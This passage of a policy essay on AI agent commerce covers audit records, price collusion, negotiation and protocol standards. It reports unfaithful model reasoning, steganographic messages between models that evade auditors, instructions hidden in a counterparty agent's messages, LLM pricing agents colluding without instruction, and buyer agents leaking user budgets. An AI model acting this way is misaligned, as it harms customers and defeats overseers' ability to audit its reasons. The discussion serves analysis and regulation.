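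Selective disclosure works well when people know in advance which field matters. In a dispute over what the agents said, an arbitrator may have to read the whole conversation. Companies could keep sealed records for such cases, which nobody can read until there is a specified reason to open them. Suppose the Aurora encrypts its messages and splits the key into three parts, any two of which can reconstruct it. The hotel holds one part, the maker of Marta's agent holds another, and an arbitration service holds the third. If Marta complains, the agent's maker and the arbitration service can combine their parts, and the hotel cannot stop them from opening the record. If nobody complains within 13 months, all three destroy their parts.

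After that, nobody can read the messages, but their hashes can stay in the chain, so later entries are still checkable. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* similarly keeps sensitive records off the public blockchain and posts only their hashes.

Sealing a receipt in Figuera's design encrypts its contents, but the label outside still identifies the service's signing key and contains a code for the agent's token. An observer might be able to count the Aurora's receipts each day and estimate how busy the hotel was, or see that one customer's agent had contacted three hotels in an hour. Also, if the owner loses her key, she cannot read her own receipts.

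Somebody has to define the valid reasons for opening a record. A complaint from one of the parties should clearly qualify, as should a court order for a named booking. A request for every booking by guests from a certain country should fail, even if it comes from an official. Key holders would become targets, as the carriers' wiretap systems did under CALEA, but an intruder would have to break into two organisations to open a record. Two key holders could also collude, so the arbitration service should log each opening and, unless a court forbids it, notify the customer.

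### What a complete record cannot show

A complete record would show that Marta's agent accepted 165 euros when its limit was 150, but not why. The agent may have misread the limit, treated breakfast as a separate purchase, or followed an instruction that the hotel's agent had hidden in a message. Zhao similarly notes that a record of a person approving an action does not prove that the person understood it.

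The agent's working notes may help, but investigators should not take them as a full explanation. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave language models test questions with hints to the answers and checked whether the models' written reasoning mentioned the hints they had used. The reasoning of the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them only about a quarter of the time.

Rerunning the software is often more informative. If the company has kept the exact version, an engineer can repeat Marta's negotiation a thousand times with the hotel's last message and a thousand times without it. If the agent exceeds the limit in 300 runs with the message and in none without it, the message very probably caused the overspending, even if the notes record a different reason. The test's reliability depends on how accurately the configuration was preserved, and the test becomes impossible once the company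 has retired the model.

Agents may also exchange content that people cannot read. Two agents from the same maker, for example, might communicate more efficiently through long lists of numbers that only their models can interpret. An arbitrator could not understand such an exchange even with a complete log. A law could reasonably require that any term binding a customer appear in plain language, and a court could refuse to enforce any term that did not.

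That rule would protect Marta from hidden terms but would not make the rest of the conversation transparent. Researchers have shown that language models can conceal messages in text that looks ordinary to a human reader. An auditor who reads everything two agents wrote to each other and finds nothing wrong therefore cannot rule out that the text contained hidden messages.

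## Would openness help sellers collude?

Sellers collude when they keep prices above the level competition would produce. They may do this by agreement, or each may have learned not to undercut the other, which economists call tacit collusion. Two sellers' agents could keep prices high without hidden messages if each could see what the other was charging. The hotel next door to the Aurora can easily find out that the Aurora's agent opens at 165 euros, but not that Marta paid 140. A public feed of every offer and sale would help Marta find the cheapest room, but it would also show the hotel next door each discount the Aurora gave.

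### How quickly would a rival notice a discount?

Suppose the Aurora and its neighbour are equally good and have no other competitors. While both charge a high price, each earns €10,000 a period. If the Aurora secretly undercuts its neighbour, it takes all the guests and earns €20,000 a period until the neighbour notices. The neighbour then cuts its own price, and both earn nothing from then on.

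Later money is worth less to a hotel, partly because the market may change before it arrives. A discount factor of 0.9 means that each hotel values 10 in the next period as much as 9 now. If the neighbour takes T periods to notice, the Aurora faces this choice:

```
Keep the high price:  10 + 10 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.9² + ...  = 100
Undercut:             20 a period for T periods        = 200 × (1 − 0.9^T)

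 T    0.9^T    Undercutting is worth    Better choice
 1    0.900            20.0             keep the high price
 3    0.729            54.2             keep the high price
 6    0.531            93.7             keep the high price
 7    0.478           104.3             undercut
12    0.282           143.5             undercut
```

Collusion holds if 0.9 to the power T is at least 0.5, where T is the delay in periods, so it survives a delay of six periods but fails at seven. A live feed would cut the delay to one period, and undercutting would then be worth only 20. More sellers make collusion harder. If four hotels shared the same total of 20, the threshold would rise from 0.5 to 0.75, and collusion would fail once the delay reached three periods.

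The model shows when collusion can last but doesn't cover how it starts. The hotels still have to arrive at the same high price, and a new hotel may open nearby and undercut them both.

### Messages in airline fares

U.S. airlines found a way to settle on prices without talking to each other. They jointly owned the Airline Tariff Publishing Company (ATP), which collected nearly every domestic fare at least once each working day and sent the changes to all the airlines and to travel agents' booking systems. The government sued ATP and eight airlines in December 1992. The Department of Justice's *United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company, et al* (1994) explains how, in the department's view, the airlines used the system to negotiate.

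An airline could give a fare a first ticket date, when it would go on sale, and a last ticket date, when sales would end. It could also attach a footnote code such as "A" or "32". To propose an increase, an airline filed a higher fare with a first ticket date in the future. No customer could buy the fare yet, so the airline risked no sales. If its rivals filed the same fare with the same date, they all raised prices together. Otherwise, the airline could postpone the date or drop the increase.

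In April 1989 American Airlines was offering discounts on a few daily flights between Dallas and Chicago. Delta offered the same discounts on all its flights on the route. American responded with three filings:

```
American's filings (simplified)
  Dallas–Chicago   discount on all flights    ends in a few days
  Dallas–Chicago   discount on two flights    starts later
  Dallas–Atlanta   same discount              ends in a few days
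```

Dallas and Atlanta were both Delta hubs, so the third discount hurt Delta. American gave it the same footnote code and end date as the first, linking the two routes. A Delta employee called the third discount "obvious retaliation". Delta then limited its Chicago discount to two flights, and American withdrew the Atlanta fares before their stated end date. Many travellers paid up to $138 more for a round trip between Dallas and Chicago.

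The government identified more than 50 such agreements, covering hundreds of routes. Its economist estimated that one agreement cost travellers at least $11 million on 29 of the roughly 400 routes it affected. No court tested these claims, because the airlines settled without admitting anything. But the Department of Justice had good evidence that the dates were not meant for customers, because they would have been wrong 54% of the time.

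The ten-year settlement banned first ticket dates. It allowed last ticket dates mainly for sales an airline advertised to the public and for matching a rival's sale. It also banned duplicate and empty footnotes, and fares an airline filed only to send a signal. ATP could no longer show airlines a fare change before sending it to the booking systems. Airlines could still publish every fare they were selling and take their rivals' public fares into account.

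The settlement therefore left prices visible but removed the easy ways for airlines to discuss them. That may not have been enough to prevent collusion, since the economist Amalia Miller later found that fares fell during the investigation but rose again after the settlement.

Agents could misuse a public listing of offers in the same way. The Aurora can list a room at 180 euros for bookings that open next month and watch its neighbour's reaction without losing a guest, whereas selling at 180 today would lose it guests unless the neighbour followed. A free-text field on an Agent Card could serve the same purpose as a fare footnote.

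### Denmark publishes the price of concrete

Danish concrete makers had public list prices but gave customers large confidential discounts. Denmark's competition authority thought buyers would bargain harder if they knew what others paid, so in October 1993 it decided to publish the actual prices of individual firms for two grades of concrete in three regions.

Average prices for those grades rose by 15–20% within a year, while general inflation was 1–2%. *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997) looks most closely at Aarhus, where four plants had nearly the whole market. Prices there rose by 20–25% between April and July 1994, just after the first figures appeared. The plants' prices had differed from the average by as much as 30%, but that gap shrank to 2–4%.

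The recovery in construction doesn't explain the rise in prices. Concrete production grew by almost 20% in 1994 but was still below its 1991 level, and in 1987 the industry had made over 50% more concrete while using only about 41% of its capacity. Costs don't explain the rise either, because wages and energy prices hardly moved and cement became cheaper.

Albaek and colleagues acknowledge that they had no prices from before January 1994 and none from regions where the authority published nothing. The regional pattern partly makes up for this gap. Prices rose much less around Copenhagen, where the published figures covered only half the plants, and in Northern Jutland, where the plants were too far apart to compete much.

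Publication could have raised prices even without collusion. Once a discount is public, every customer can ask for it, so a firm that would have given one builder 30% off may decide not to offer that discount to anyone. Builders pay more whether or not the firms collude. The authority stopped publishing in 1996, after concluding that actual prices had moved closer to list prices only because they had risen.

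The authority typically published the prices three months late, so a short delay does not make named prices safe to publish.

### AI agents that set prices

Before language models showed a risk of collusion, Calvano and colleagues found in 2020 that two programs learning by trial and error could learn to keep prices high and to punish a rival that undercut them. There is also some evidence from real markets. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports that in German towns with two competing petrol stations, profit margins rose by 28% when both adopted pricing software. Local monopolies, which had no local rival to collude with, did not change their prices.

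Fish and colleagues then gave the job to agents based on GPT-4 and told them only to maximise long-run profit. The agents soon charged more than competition would have allowed. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) uses the term "autonomous algorithmic collusion" for such results, which nobody designed the software to produce.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which visibility had a large effect on prices. Two sellers, both run by a version of DeepSeek-R1, set prices for up to 1,000 rounds. The competitive price was $1.47, and a monopolist would have charged about $1.92. When each agent could see the other's past prices, they settled at about $1.80, 22% above the competitive price. When one agent could see only its own records, the average price was 7% above the competitive price. In the run the paper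 describes in detail, that agent mostly kept its price at $1.60, and its better-informed rival undercut it at $1.55.

This supports the model, but the experiment had only ten runs per condition. It also blinded only one seller, so it doesn't show what would happen if neither could see the other's prices, which is closer to the situation of two hotels that haggle in private.

Adding sellers seemed to weaken collusion. Keppo and colleagues found that three agents charged 36% above the competitive price for two sellers, four charged 11% above it and five charged 3%. But the competitive price itself falls as sellers are added. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) gives a competitive price of $1.33 for four sellers in what appears to be the same market. The four agents' average price of $1.63 is about 23% above that, so a fourth seller may have weakened collusion less than the 11% suggests.

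Lee's own experiment, from October 2026, tested whether agents from different companies also collude. Four sellers used the cheapest current models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, with as little reasoning as the settings allowed. They set prices for 200 rounds without communicating, and each could see the last 20 rounds of everyone's prices. The table shows how much of the extra profit available from perfect collusion they earned, averaged over 20 runs:

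| Sellers | Share of the extra profit |
|---|---|
| Four Claude agents | 79% |
| Four Gemini agents | 72% |
| Four DeepSeek agents | 24% |
| Four GPT agents | −15% |
| Two Gemini and two Claude | 92% |
| One of each | 2% |

In most runs, the GPT agents drifted to prices above even the monopoly level and drove customers away, so their negative figure does not mean that buyers did well. The table also shows that mixing models does not reliably prevent collusion, since Gemini and Claude colluded more together than either did alone. Across all the mixed markets, Lee found no significant difference from single-model markets. Gemini always opened with the highest price, but DeepSeek and Claude earned more when they shared a market with it, because they charged slightly less. A regulator that punished only the firm that raised prices first might therefore miss the firms that profited most.

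Companies could tell their agents not to collude, but the evidence on whether this works is mixed. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to such an instruction. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, whose 2026 experiment Lee describes, found that a ban in the prompt did not reduce collusion but outside enforcement did.

Hiding information can also backfire. Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Information Disclosure in Algorithmic Pricing*, simulated two pricing programs that learned by trial and error in a market where demand varied between high and low. When the programs gave a lot of weight to future profits, they earned more if they weren't told the current level of demand. Both could always see each other's last price, so the result is a reason to be cautious about hiding market forecasts, but it doesn't support publishing rivals' discounts.

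These simulated markets were all simpler than the hotel trade in Lisbon, which has hundreds of hotels and guests who haggle. The results are most relevant to markets with two or three sellers whose agents interact every day.

### When a weaker agent faces a stronger one

A seller with a better agent can negotiate a higher price without colluding. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested older models bargaining over cars, electronics and homes. Buyers with a weaker agent paid 1–2% more than in deals between two strong agents, and sellers with a weaker agent took in 7–14% less.

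Many buyers' agents also revealed their users' budgets when the seller asked, though they had instructions not to do so unless necessary. The seller then aimed for that figure, and some agents paid more than the list price.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees in December 2025. In the version whose deals were honored, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two parallel versions, Anthropic randomly gave some people its strongest model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, and others the smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. A broken bicycle sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku.

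The people with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals at 4.06, and people with Opus rated theirs at 4.05. The participants were colleagues spending gift money, so strangers with more at stake might examine their deals more closely.

Paying for a more capable model does not guarantee a better bargain. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Among models from the same company, the more capable one usually got the better share. Against the same GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer kept 37.9% of the gains from the deal and the smaller GPT-5-mini kept 35.2%. This pattern did not hold between companies, and Alibaba's top model was the weakest seller, keeping 27%.

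More capable models did protect users from losing money. The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, and the strongest never did. An ordinary program that checks a contract's profit before the agent signs could prevent most of those losses, much as AP2's checks enforce Marta's price limit.

### What secrecy would cost buyers and investigators

Visible prices help people with weak agents most, because a posted price is the same however badly the agent bargains. They can also lower prices for everybody. Israel made supermarket chains put their prices online in 2015, and Itai Ater and Oren Rigbi found that prices then fell by about 4–5%. But when Chile did the same for petrol stations in 2012, Fernando Luco found that margins rose by about 9%, though by less where drivers searched more.

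The difference probably depends on whether buyers or sellers make more use of the information. Danish builders bought concrete from a few plants that watched one another closely, so the plants gained more than the builders. Shopping agents could give buyers more of the benefit, since an agent can compare every listed price in seconds. Shops that block outside agents reduce that advantage.

Investigators need records because high prices alone do not prove that sellers agreed on anything. In the airline case, the government could match one airline's filings to another's replies, and it had employees' notes explaining what the filings meant. A Continental employee wrote that the airline could delay an increase "again and again" until every carrier cooperated.

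Agents leave similar notes. In Lee's experiment, 53% of the Gemini agents' notes contained some form of "cooperate" or "coordinate". This is weaker evidence than the Delta employee's remark, because an agent's notes may not give its real reasons, but it would justify rerunning the agent to see how it responds when a rival cuts its price.

### The law on shared pricing software

American antitrust law prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Sellers who only watch and follow each other's prices have not broken it, even if customers pay as much as they would to a cartel. If people agree on prices and let software carry out the agreement, the ordinary rules apply, as they did to British poster sellers who used simple pricing programs to run a cartel on Amazon.

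Competitors who buy the same software are a harder case. RealPage collected landlords' rental data and recommended rents to them. The US Justice Department sued it in 2024 for letting landlords share confidential information through its software. Under a settlement announced in November 2025, RealPage agreed to stop using competitors' confidential data to recommend current rents, and to train its models on such data only once it is at least 12 months old. Keppo and colleagues think their experiment with the blinded seller supports the government's theory.

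In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit ruled for Las Vegas hotels whose guests had sued over shared pricing software. The software did not pool the hotels' confidential data, and the court held that competitors do not restrain trade merely because each buys the same product. Some states have gone further. Since January 2026, California has expressly prohibited using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, and pressuring another business to adopt the algorithm's recommended price. New York has banned landlords from using software that coordinates rents.

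EU law covers both agreements and "concerted practices", in which competitors knowingly cooperate without a formal agreement. In 2016 the EU's highest court considered a Lithuanian booking system that had sent travel agencies a message announcing a 3% cap on online discounts. The court ruled that an agency that knew of the message and did not object could be presumed to have gone along with the cap. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines treat sharing sensitive data through a common algorithm much like sharing it directly, and hold a company responsible for what its pricing software does. But European companies, too, are allowed to adapt on their own to prices they can see.

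Neither legal system clearly covers two agents that learn, separately and without contact, that undercutting each other is unprofitable. The law deals better with a company that runs sales agents for both the Aurora and its neighbour. If the company used one hotel's lowest price to advise the other, both hotels could face legal trouble. It could do this over a secret protocol, so keeping protocols closed would not prevent collusion.

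### What is safe to publish?

The risk depends on what becomes visible, to whom and how soon:

| What becomes visible | To whom | Risk of collusion |
|---|---|---|
| The message format | Everyone | Low, if it has no fields that only rivals would use |
| Live offers and sales, with the seller's name | Everyone, including rivals | High where there are few sellers |
| Named prices after three months | Everyone, including rivals | Still considerable, as in Denmark |
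| Averages for many sellers after a year | Everyone | Low |
| Full records after a delay | A regulator only | Low, unless they leak |

A published message format reveals no prices. It could make collusion slightly easier by helping sellers compare each other's offers, though it would also help buyers' agents compare them.

When the records go to a regulator, restricting who can read them matters more than delaying access. The neighbour learns nothing about the Aurora's discounts as long as the regulator keeps them confidential, and delaying or sealing the records limits the damage if somebody steals them.

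Marta's agent can compare prices by asking three hotels for private quotes, so she does not need a public feed and no hotel has to see what the others offered. A market that does publish live offers could follow the airline rule and list only what a customer can buy immediately.

Private quotes are not perfectly secret, because the hotel next door could send an agent to pose as a guest and ask for a price every hour. That agent would learn only what the Aurora offers a stranger. A public feed would also expose the Aurora's discounts, such as the price it accepted from Marta after an hour of haggling and the rate it charges a company that books 50 rooms a month.

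## Who should set the standard, and when?

A published message format carries little risk of collusion, but someone has to write it and decide whether other firms must use it. Besides the companies that sell agents, an internet standards body and the US and Chinese governments have now started work on this.

A government that wants everyone to use one standard also has to decide when to require it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a new technology is easy to change, but nobody yet knows which changes it needs. By the time people know, they have built so much around it that changing it is expensive.

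Suppose that requiring a bad protocol would cost hotels and agent makers €100 million. The chance of choosing a bad one is 50% today and halves each year as people gain experience. Meanwhile, firms keep building systems on other protocols. Converting those systems would cost €5 million today, and the cost doubles each year:

```
Costs in millions of euros

Year   Expected cost of     Cost of       Total
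       a bad choice         conversion
 0         50.0                 5          55.0
 1         25.0                10          35.0
 2         12.5                20          32.5
 3          6.3                40          46.3
 4          3.1                80          83.1
```

In this example, the best time to act is year 2. If conversion cost a quarter as much, the best time would be year 3. Nobody has real figures like these, but the example suggests that cheaper conversion is a reason to wait.

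Luís Cabral and Tobias Kretschmer's *Standards Battles and Public Policy* (2007) uses a formal model to study when a government should support one of two competing standards, and which one. It finds that an impatient government should support the leading standard at once, while a patient one should wait and, if it steps in, support the standard that is behind. Users will probably adopt the leader anyway, so the main danger is that a better rival disappears because of an unlucky start.

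### One mobile standard or four

Europe chose its digital mobile standard, GSM, early. In the mid-1980s European countries had several incompatible analogue systems, so a British car phone did not work in France. Engineers from the national telephone authorities tested working prototypes in Paris in 1986 and settled the main design in 1987. That same year, operators from 13 countries promised to open networks by 1991, and the European Community reserved the same frequencies for GSM in every member state.

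The United States did the reverse. The FCC had required a single analogue standard in the early 1980s, but from 1988 it let carriers choose their own digital technology. By the late 1990s they were using four digital standards, including GSM, and a customer who changed carriers often had to buy a new phone.

In 1995 the United States had about 13 mobile subscriptions per 100 people, while Britain had 10 and Germany 5, according to the International Telecommunication Union. By 2000 the United States had 39, Britain 74 and Germany 59. Europe's common standard probably helped, since it let manufacturers make one phone for the whole continent. But two other differences could each explain part of the gap. Americans usually paid to receive mobile calls, while in Europe the caller paid, and prepaid cards spread much faster in Europe.

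Cross-country studies partly support GSM's approach. Harald Gruber and Frank Verboven found in 2001 that a single standard had considerably sped up the adoption of analogue phones, although their data ended too early to settle the question for digital ones. Heli Koski and Tobias Kretschmer (2005) studied digital phones in 32 industrialised countries and found that service began earlier where there was a single standard, but that prices could be higher because operators competed less. By the mid-2000s, Americans paid roughly a third as much per minute as Western Europeans, although the American figures also counted incoming minutes.

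The American policy also left room for CDMA, a method of sharing radio frequencies that the Californian company Qualcomm developed after Europe had made its choice. CDMA proved useful enough that European engineers based their own third-generation standard on a version of it in 1998. If every country had required GSM, Qualcomm would have struggled to find carriers to try CDMA. But South Korea made CDMA compulsory in the 1990s and built a strong mobile industry, so a mandate could work with either design.

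Europe's early choice locked in some mistakes. Under GSM, the network checks a phone's identity but the phone can't check the network's, so an attacker with a fake mast can trick nearby phones into connecting. The third-generation standard corrected this, but phones kept accepting GSM connections for decades. The 1987 law also reserved frequencies for GSM until 2009, which delayed their use for newer technology.

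### The official protocols that lost

In the 1980s, governments also backed a set of computer network protocols called Open Systems Interconnection (OSI). The International Organization for Standardization had begun work on OSI in 1977, and many experts expected it to replace TCP/IP, the protocols that now run the internet. From August 1990, US federal agencies had to include OSI when they bought new network equipment. Britain and the European Community had similar purchasing policies.

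The American rule required agencies to buy OSI, but not to use it. Many bought the software and kept using TCP/IP, which already worked. TCP/IP had run the Pentagon's research network since 1983, and the University of California, Berkeley distributed it with its version of the Unix operating system. Anyone could download the TCP/IP specifications for free, whereas the OSI documents cost money. OSI also had so many options that two products could conform to it and still be unable to communicate. The US government dropped its requirement in 1995.

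*OSI: The Internet That Wasn't* (2013), by the historian Andrew Russell, describes committees in which rival companies and countries slowed one another down. TCP/IP, which won out over OSI, had government support too, so OSI's failure does not prove that governments should leave standards to the market, as is sometimes claimed. The Pentagon paid for TCP/IP and made its own network switch to it, and the National Science Foundation chose it for the network that linked American universities. These agencies required a protocol that engineers had already made to work, and they used it themselves.

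GSM's designers had also compared prototypes before choosing one, and the operators had promised to build networks. OSI's committees wrote much of their standard before anyone had used it on a large scale. One part of the wider OSI effort, X.509, survived because internet engineers found it useful and adapted it. This 1988 format for certificates that link a key to its owner now helps secure almost every online purchase.

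### Who controls A2A and MCP?

The main agent protocols are further along than OSI ever was. The Linux Foundation reported that by April, Microsoft and Amazon had built A2A into their cloud platforms, and developers could use it through ready-made software in five programming languages.

Google gave its A2A protocol to the Linux Foundation in June 2025. The steering committee that took over technical decisions had one seat for each of eight companies that sell software or computing services: Amazon, Cisco, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow. Hotels and shops could propose changes, but they had no vote, and neither did consumer groups.

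MCP's maintainers take part as individuals, and the lead maintainers can veto a change. This didn't change when Anthropic gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, in December 2025. The Agentic AI Foundation's board, which includes its largest paying members, controls the budget and decides which projects to admit.

None of these companies has the kind of veto AT&T had. Anyone may copy either protocol and develop a separate version. But a new version would be of little use to the Aurora if the big cloud companies stayed with the original.

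**Patents.** A2A uses the Apache 2.0 licence, and MCP has been moving to it from the older MIT licence, which does not mention patents. Under Apache 2.0, each contributor gives users permission to use any of its patents that its contribution would otherwise infringe. Users lose that permission if they file a lawsuit claiming that the software infringes a patent.

A company that never contributed has promised nothing and could demand royalties later. It is also less clear that the licence protects a firm that writes its own software from the specification without copying the project's material.

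GSM had trouble with patents of this kind. Rudi Bekkers, Geert Duysters and Bart Verspagen found in 2002 that a few companies with essential patents, notably Motorola, had exchanged licences and come to dominate the equipment market. Standards bodies have since dealt with the problem in different ways. The World Wide Web Consortium generally makes participants license essential patents for free. The IETF makes them disclose relevant patents they know of, but allows them to charge. Before requiring A2A, a government should get every company on the protocol's steering committee to promise royalty-free licences.

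Competition is stronger among the protocols for shopping:

| Protocol | Main backers | What it standardizes |
|---|---|---|
| Universal Commerce Protocol | Google, Shopify and several large retailers | Finding products, filling a basket, paying, and service after the sale |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | OpenAI and Stripe | Checkout inside an assistant such as ChatGPT |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa | Signatures that let a shop recognise an approved agent |

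Visa's protocol could work alongside either of the others, and Meta and Sierra's Personal Agent Protocol deals mostly with signing in. Google's and OpenAI's protocols compete more directly because both cover the checkout. But a shop can support both, and a company that runs online shops for thousands of merchants can do the work once for all of them. The Aurora is therefore less likely to get stuck with the wrong checkout protocol than an American in the 1990s was with the wrong mobile phone, which usually worked with only one kind of digital network.

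### A vote in Vienna

The IETF offers a more open way to write a standard, since anyone may take part without representing a company. *Agentic AI communications* (2026), a January post on the IETF's blog, argued that standards from such a body usually spread further than one vendor's work. According to the post, there is little need to standardize how people talk to their own agents, but more need to standardize how agents communicate with other agents or tools, because these often belong to different organisations.

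Under a draft charter from that month, a working group was expected to start from an existing protocol such as A2A, according to a message Raggett (2026) posted to a World Wide Web Consortium mailing list. By July the plan had changed, and engineers from Nokia, China Mobile, Huawei, Cisco and Alibaba proposed a layer beneath A2A and MCP to keep track of long jobs involving several agents.

In the proposers' example, Marta's agent has asked one agent to book her flight for a business trip and another to book her room. She then says, "cancel the hotel, keep the flight". The cancellation has to reach the hotel agent, and any agents it has hired, without affecting the rest of the trip. The proposers argued that existing internet protocols provide only parts of what this requires.

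They put the plan to an IETF meeting in Vienna on 23 July 2026. The IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) give the results of a non-binding show of hands:

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
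| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
| Form a working group with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Willing to implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

Three-quarters of those who voted yes or no wanted a working group under the draft charter, but about the same proportion thought the charter's scope was wrong, so many presumably expected to correct it later. The last row, on willingness to implement, may matter more, because OSI had plenty of authors and still wasn't widely adopted. The IETF recorded 368 people at the session, and only 42 said they were willing to build what the group would design.

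Several engineers asked for a smaller standard. Brian Trammell wanted the group to standardize only the minimum that agents need. Stephen Farrell doubted that agents could safely pass along complicated permissions and suggested waiting until somebody had shown that they could. Santosh Pallagatti asked why the developers of MCP and A2A, which already handled such jobs at scale, would rebuild them on a new layer.

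MCP was also changing during the discussion. One participant pointed out that its next version would remove sessions, in which a server remembers an ongoing exchange, while the IETF proposal would add a new session layer. The new version of MCP came out five days later. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* describes it as a break with the earlier standard, particularly for services that run on many servers. A law passed in June requiring the then-current version of MCP would have been out of date within weeks.

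After the vote, the IETF planned a new mailing list and invited changes to the charter. Its next meeting, in San Francisco in November, took up narrower questions. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes discussions of log-ins, software identity and records of what agents do, but none of a general agent protocol. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) shows that the IETF had turned down a request for a session on these records in July. It held one four months later.

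The narrower work may be more useful than a complete protocol. Naveed Ihsanullah told the Vienna meeting that an audit trail is worth building only if investigators can find out who was responsible for an agent. Sessions end and temporary credentials expire, so the name of the company behind Marta's agent has to remain on record after both are gone.

### Washington asks, Beijing registers

The US government has left the design of agent protocols to industry. In February 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency behind the old OSI purchasing rule, began an initiative on agents. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* promised support for industry-led standards and open-source protocols, as well as research on security and identity.

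NIST began by asking for comments on agent security by 9 March and on a paper about identity and authorisation by 2 April. It also planned meetings from April on barriers to using AI in particular industries. Any guidelines that follow will be voluntary, according to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). NIST can test designs and bring rivals together with little risk of locking in a bad one, but it cannot make a reluctant company cooperate.

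China moved faster. On 26 June 2026 its standards agency announced a seven-part series, GB/Z 185-2026, which introduces a Chinese protocol for connecting agents. The parts cover overall architecture, identity codes, identity management, agent descriptions, discovery, interaction, and tool use. More than 70 companies worked on them under the guidance of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The ministry's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026) says that MCP and A2A had not produced a consensus and did not fully meet the industry's needs.

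Under the Chinese standards, an agent's operator applies to a registration service. If the agent passes verification, the service opens an account for it, assigns it a unique code, and issues credentials. Agents must check each other's identity before they interact. The service can later suspend an agent or revoke its registration.

The series is only guidance so far. SESEC, a project that tracks Chinese standards for European industry, reports in *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* that the agency plans to make the identity code compulsory after pilot tests. Standards for auditing agents and for trade between them will come later, and it isn't yet clear whether those will be binding. SESEC warns that every agent operating in China, including those from European firms, may soon need a code.

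It is sensible to try out the codes before making them compulsory. A code that a service can revoke would help with the problem rented telephone addresses caused, because revoking it would cut off an abusive agent everywhere at once. The same power could also cut off a lawful agent that officials dislike. A permanent code also threatens privacy. If Marta's agent showed the same code to a hotel, a clinic and a recruitment firm, the three could combine their records and learn a lot about her. Flanagan raises this danger for agent identity in general and points out that a service can check an agent's authority without learning who it works for.

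### Could agents simply translate?

Marro and Torr want open protocols and light conventions, with converters as a safeguard in case the industry splits. They argue that an AI model can read two companies' formats, work out which fields correspond, and write a converter that ordinary software can reuse. Work that once took engineers weeks could take a few prompts. This may seem to make a standard unnecessary, but Marro and Torr do not draw that conclusion.

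Errors are one reason for their caution, because a model can misread a field or leave it out without anyone noticing. Suppose the Aurora uses a format that Marta's agent has never seen:

```
Hotel's message:   arrival 12/03    total 140
Hotel means:       12 March         140 euros, city tax extra
Agent reads:       3 December       140 euros, city tax included
```

Small error rates add up. If a booking has 20 fields and the agent converts each correctly 99.9% of the time, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.999 to the power 20, or about 98%. About 200 of every 10,000 bookings would contain a mistake. Testing a converter before using it would catch many of these, but the hotel may change its format the following week. A common standard would define the date once for everyone.

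A published standard would also make it easier to decide who pays for a mistake. If the Aurora wrote "non-refundable" and the agent told Marta she could cancel, the hotel did nothing wrong and she approved what she saw. The agent's maker looks responsible, but it may answer that the hotel's wording was ambiguous. If the wording came from a published standard, an arbitrator could look up what it means.

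Signatures limit translation more firmly, because even a perfect translation of a signed document fails the signature check. Marta's agent can translate the hotel's signed terms to explain them to her, but it has to keep the original to prove what the hotel promised. The hotel's software also needs to recognise the format of her mandate before it can verify it. Companies that want to check each other's signed documents therefore need a common format, however well their agents translate.

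Translation helps even less when a firm refuses access. An agent that can use any website may manage a badly designed page, but it can't get past a company that closes its customer's account. Marro and Torr note that some websites already send suspected AI crawlers into a maze of meaningless pages.

Translation makes conversion cheaper, so standardizing ordinary messages late would cost less than it did for telephones. Governments can therefore let companies experiment with ordinary message formats before setting a standard. Waiting is riskier for identity and signed terms, because translation cannot repair them afterwards.

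### Four ways for a government to act

| Action | Earlier example | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy only systems that conform | OSI in US federal purchasing | Easy to reverse | Agencies buy the feature and never use it |
| Adopt an industry standard by reference | US rules on health records | Uses a design that already works | The law names an old version or gives its authors too much power |
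| Require identity alone | China's planned agent codes | Leaves companies free to change everything else | Tracking, and control by whoever issues the identities |
| Require a full protocol | GSM in Europe | One system for the whole market | An early mistake lasts for decades |

Government purchasing is the safest way to begin. Governments book many hotel rooms, and a government could require its travel supplier to accept agents from at least two unrelated makers. To avoid repeating the OSI mistake, the government should test that both agents can complete a booking and then use them for real trips. If the protocol turned out badly, it could name another in the next contract. This would do little for Marta, though, if the hotels she likes never sell to the government.

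**Adopting a standard by reference** means citing an industry document in a law instead of writing a new standard. In 2020 the United States required certified health-record software to share patients' data using a particular version of FHIR, an industry standard, and let developers move to newer versions once the government had approved them. A rule on agent purchases could adopt a standard for signed receipts in the same way. Without the approval step, the companies that control a protocol could change the law by publishing an update.

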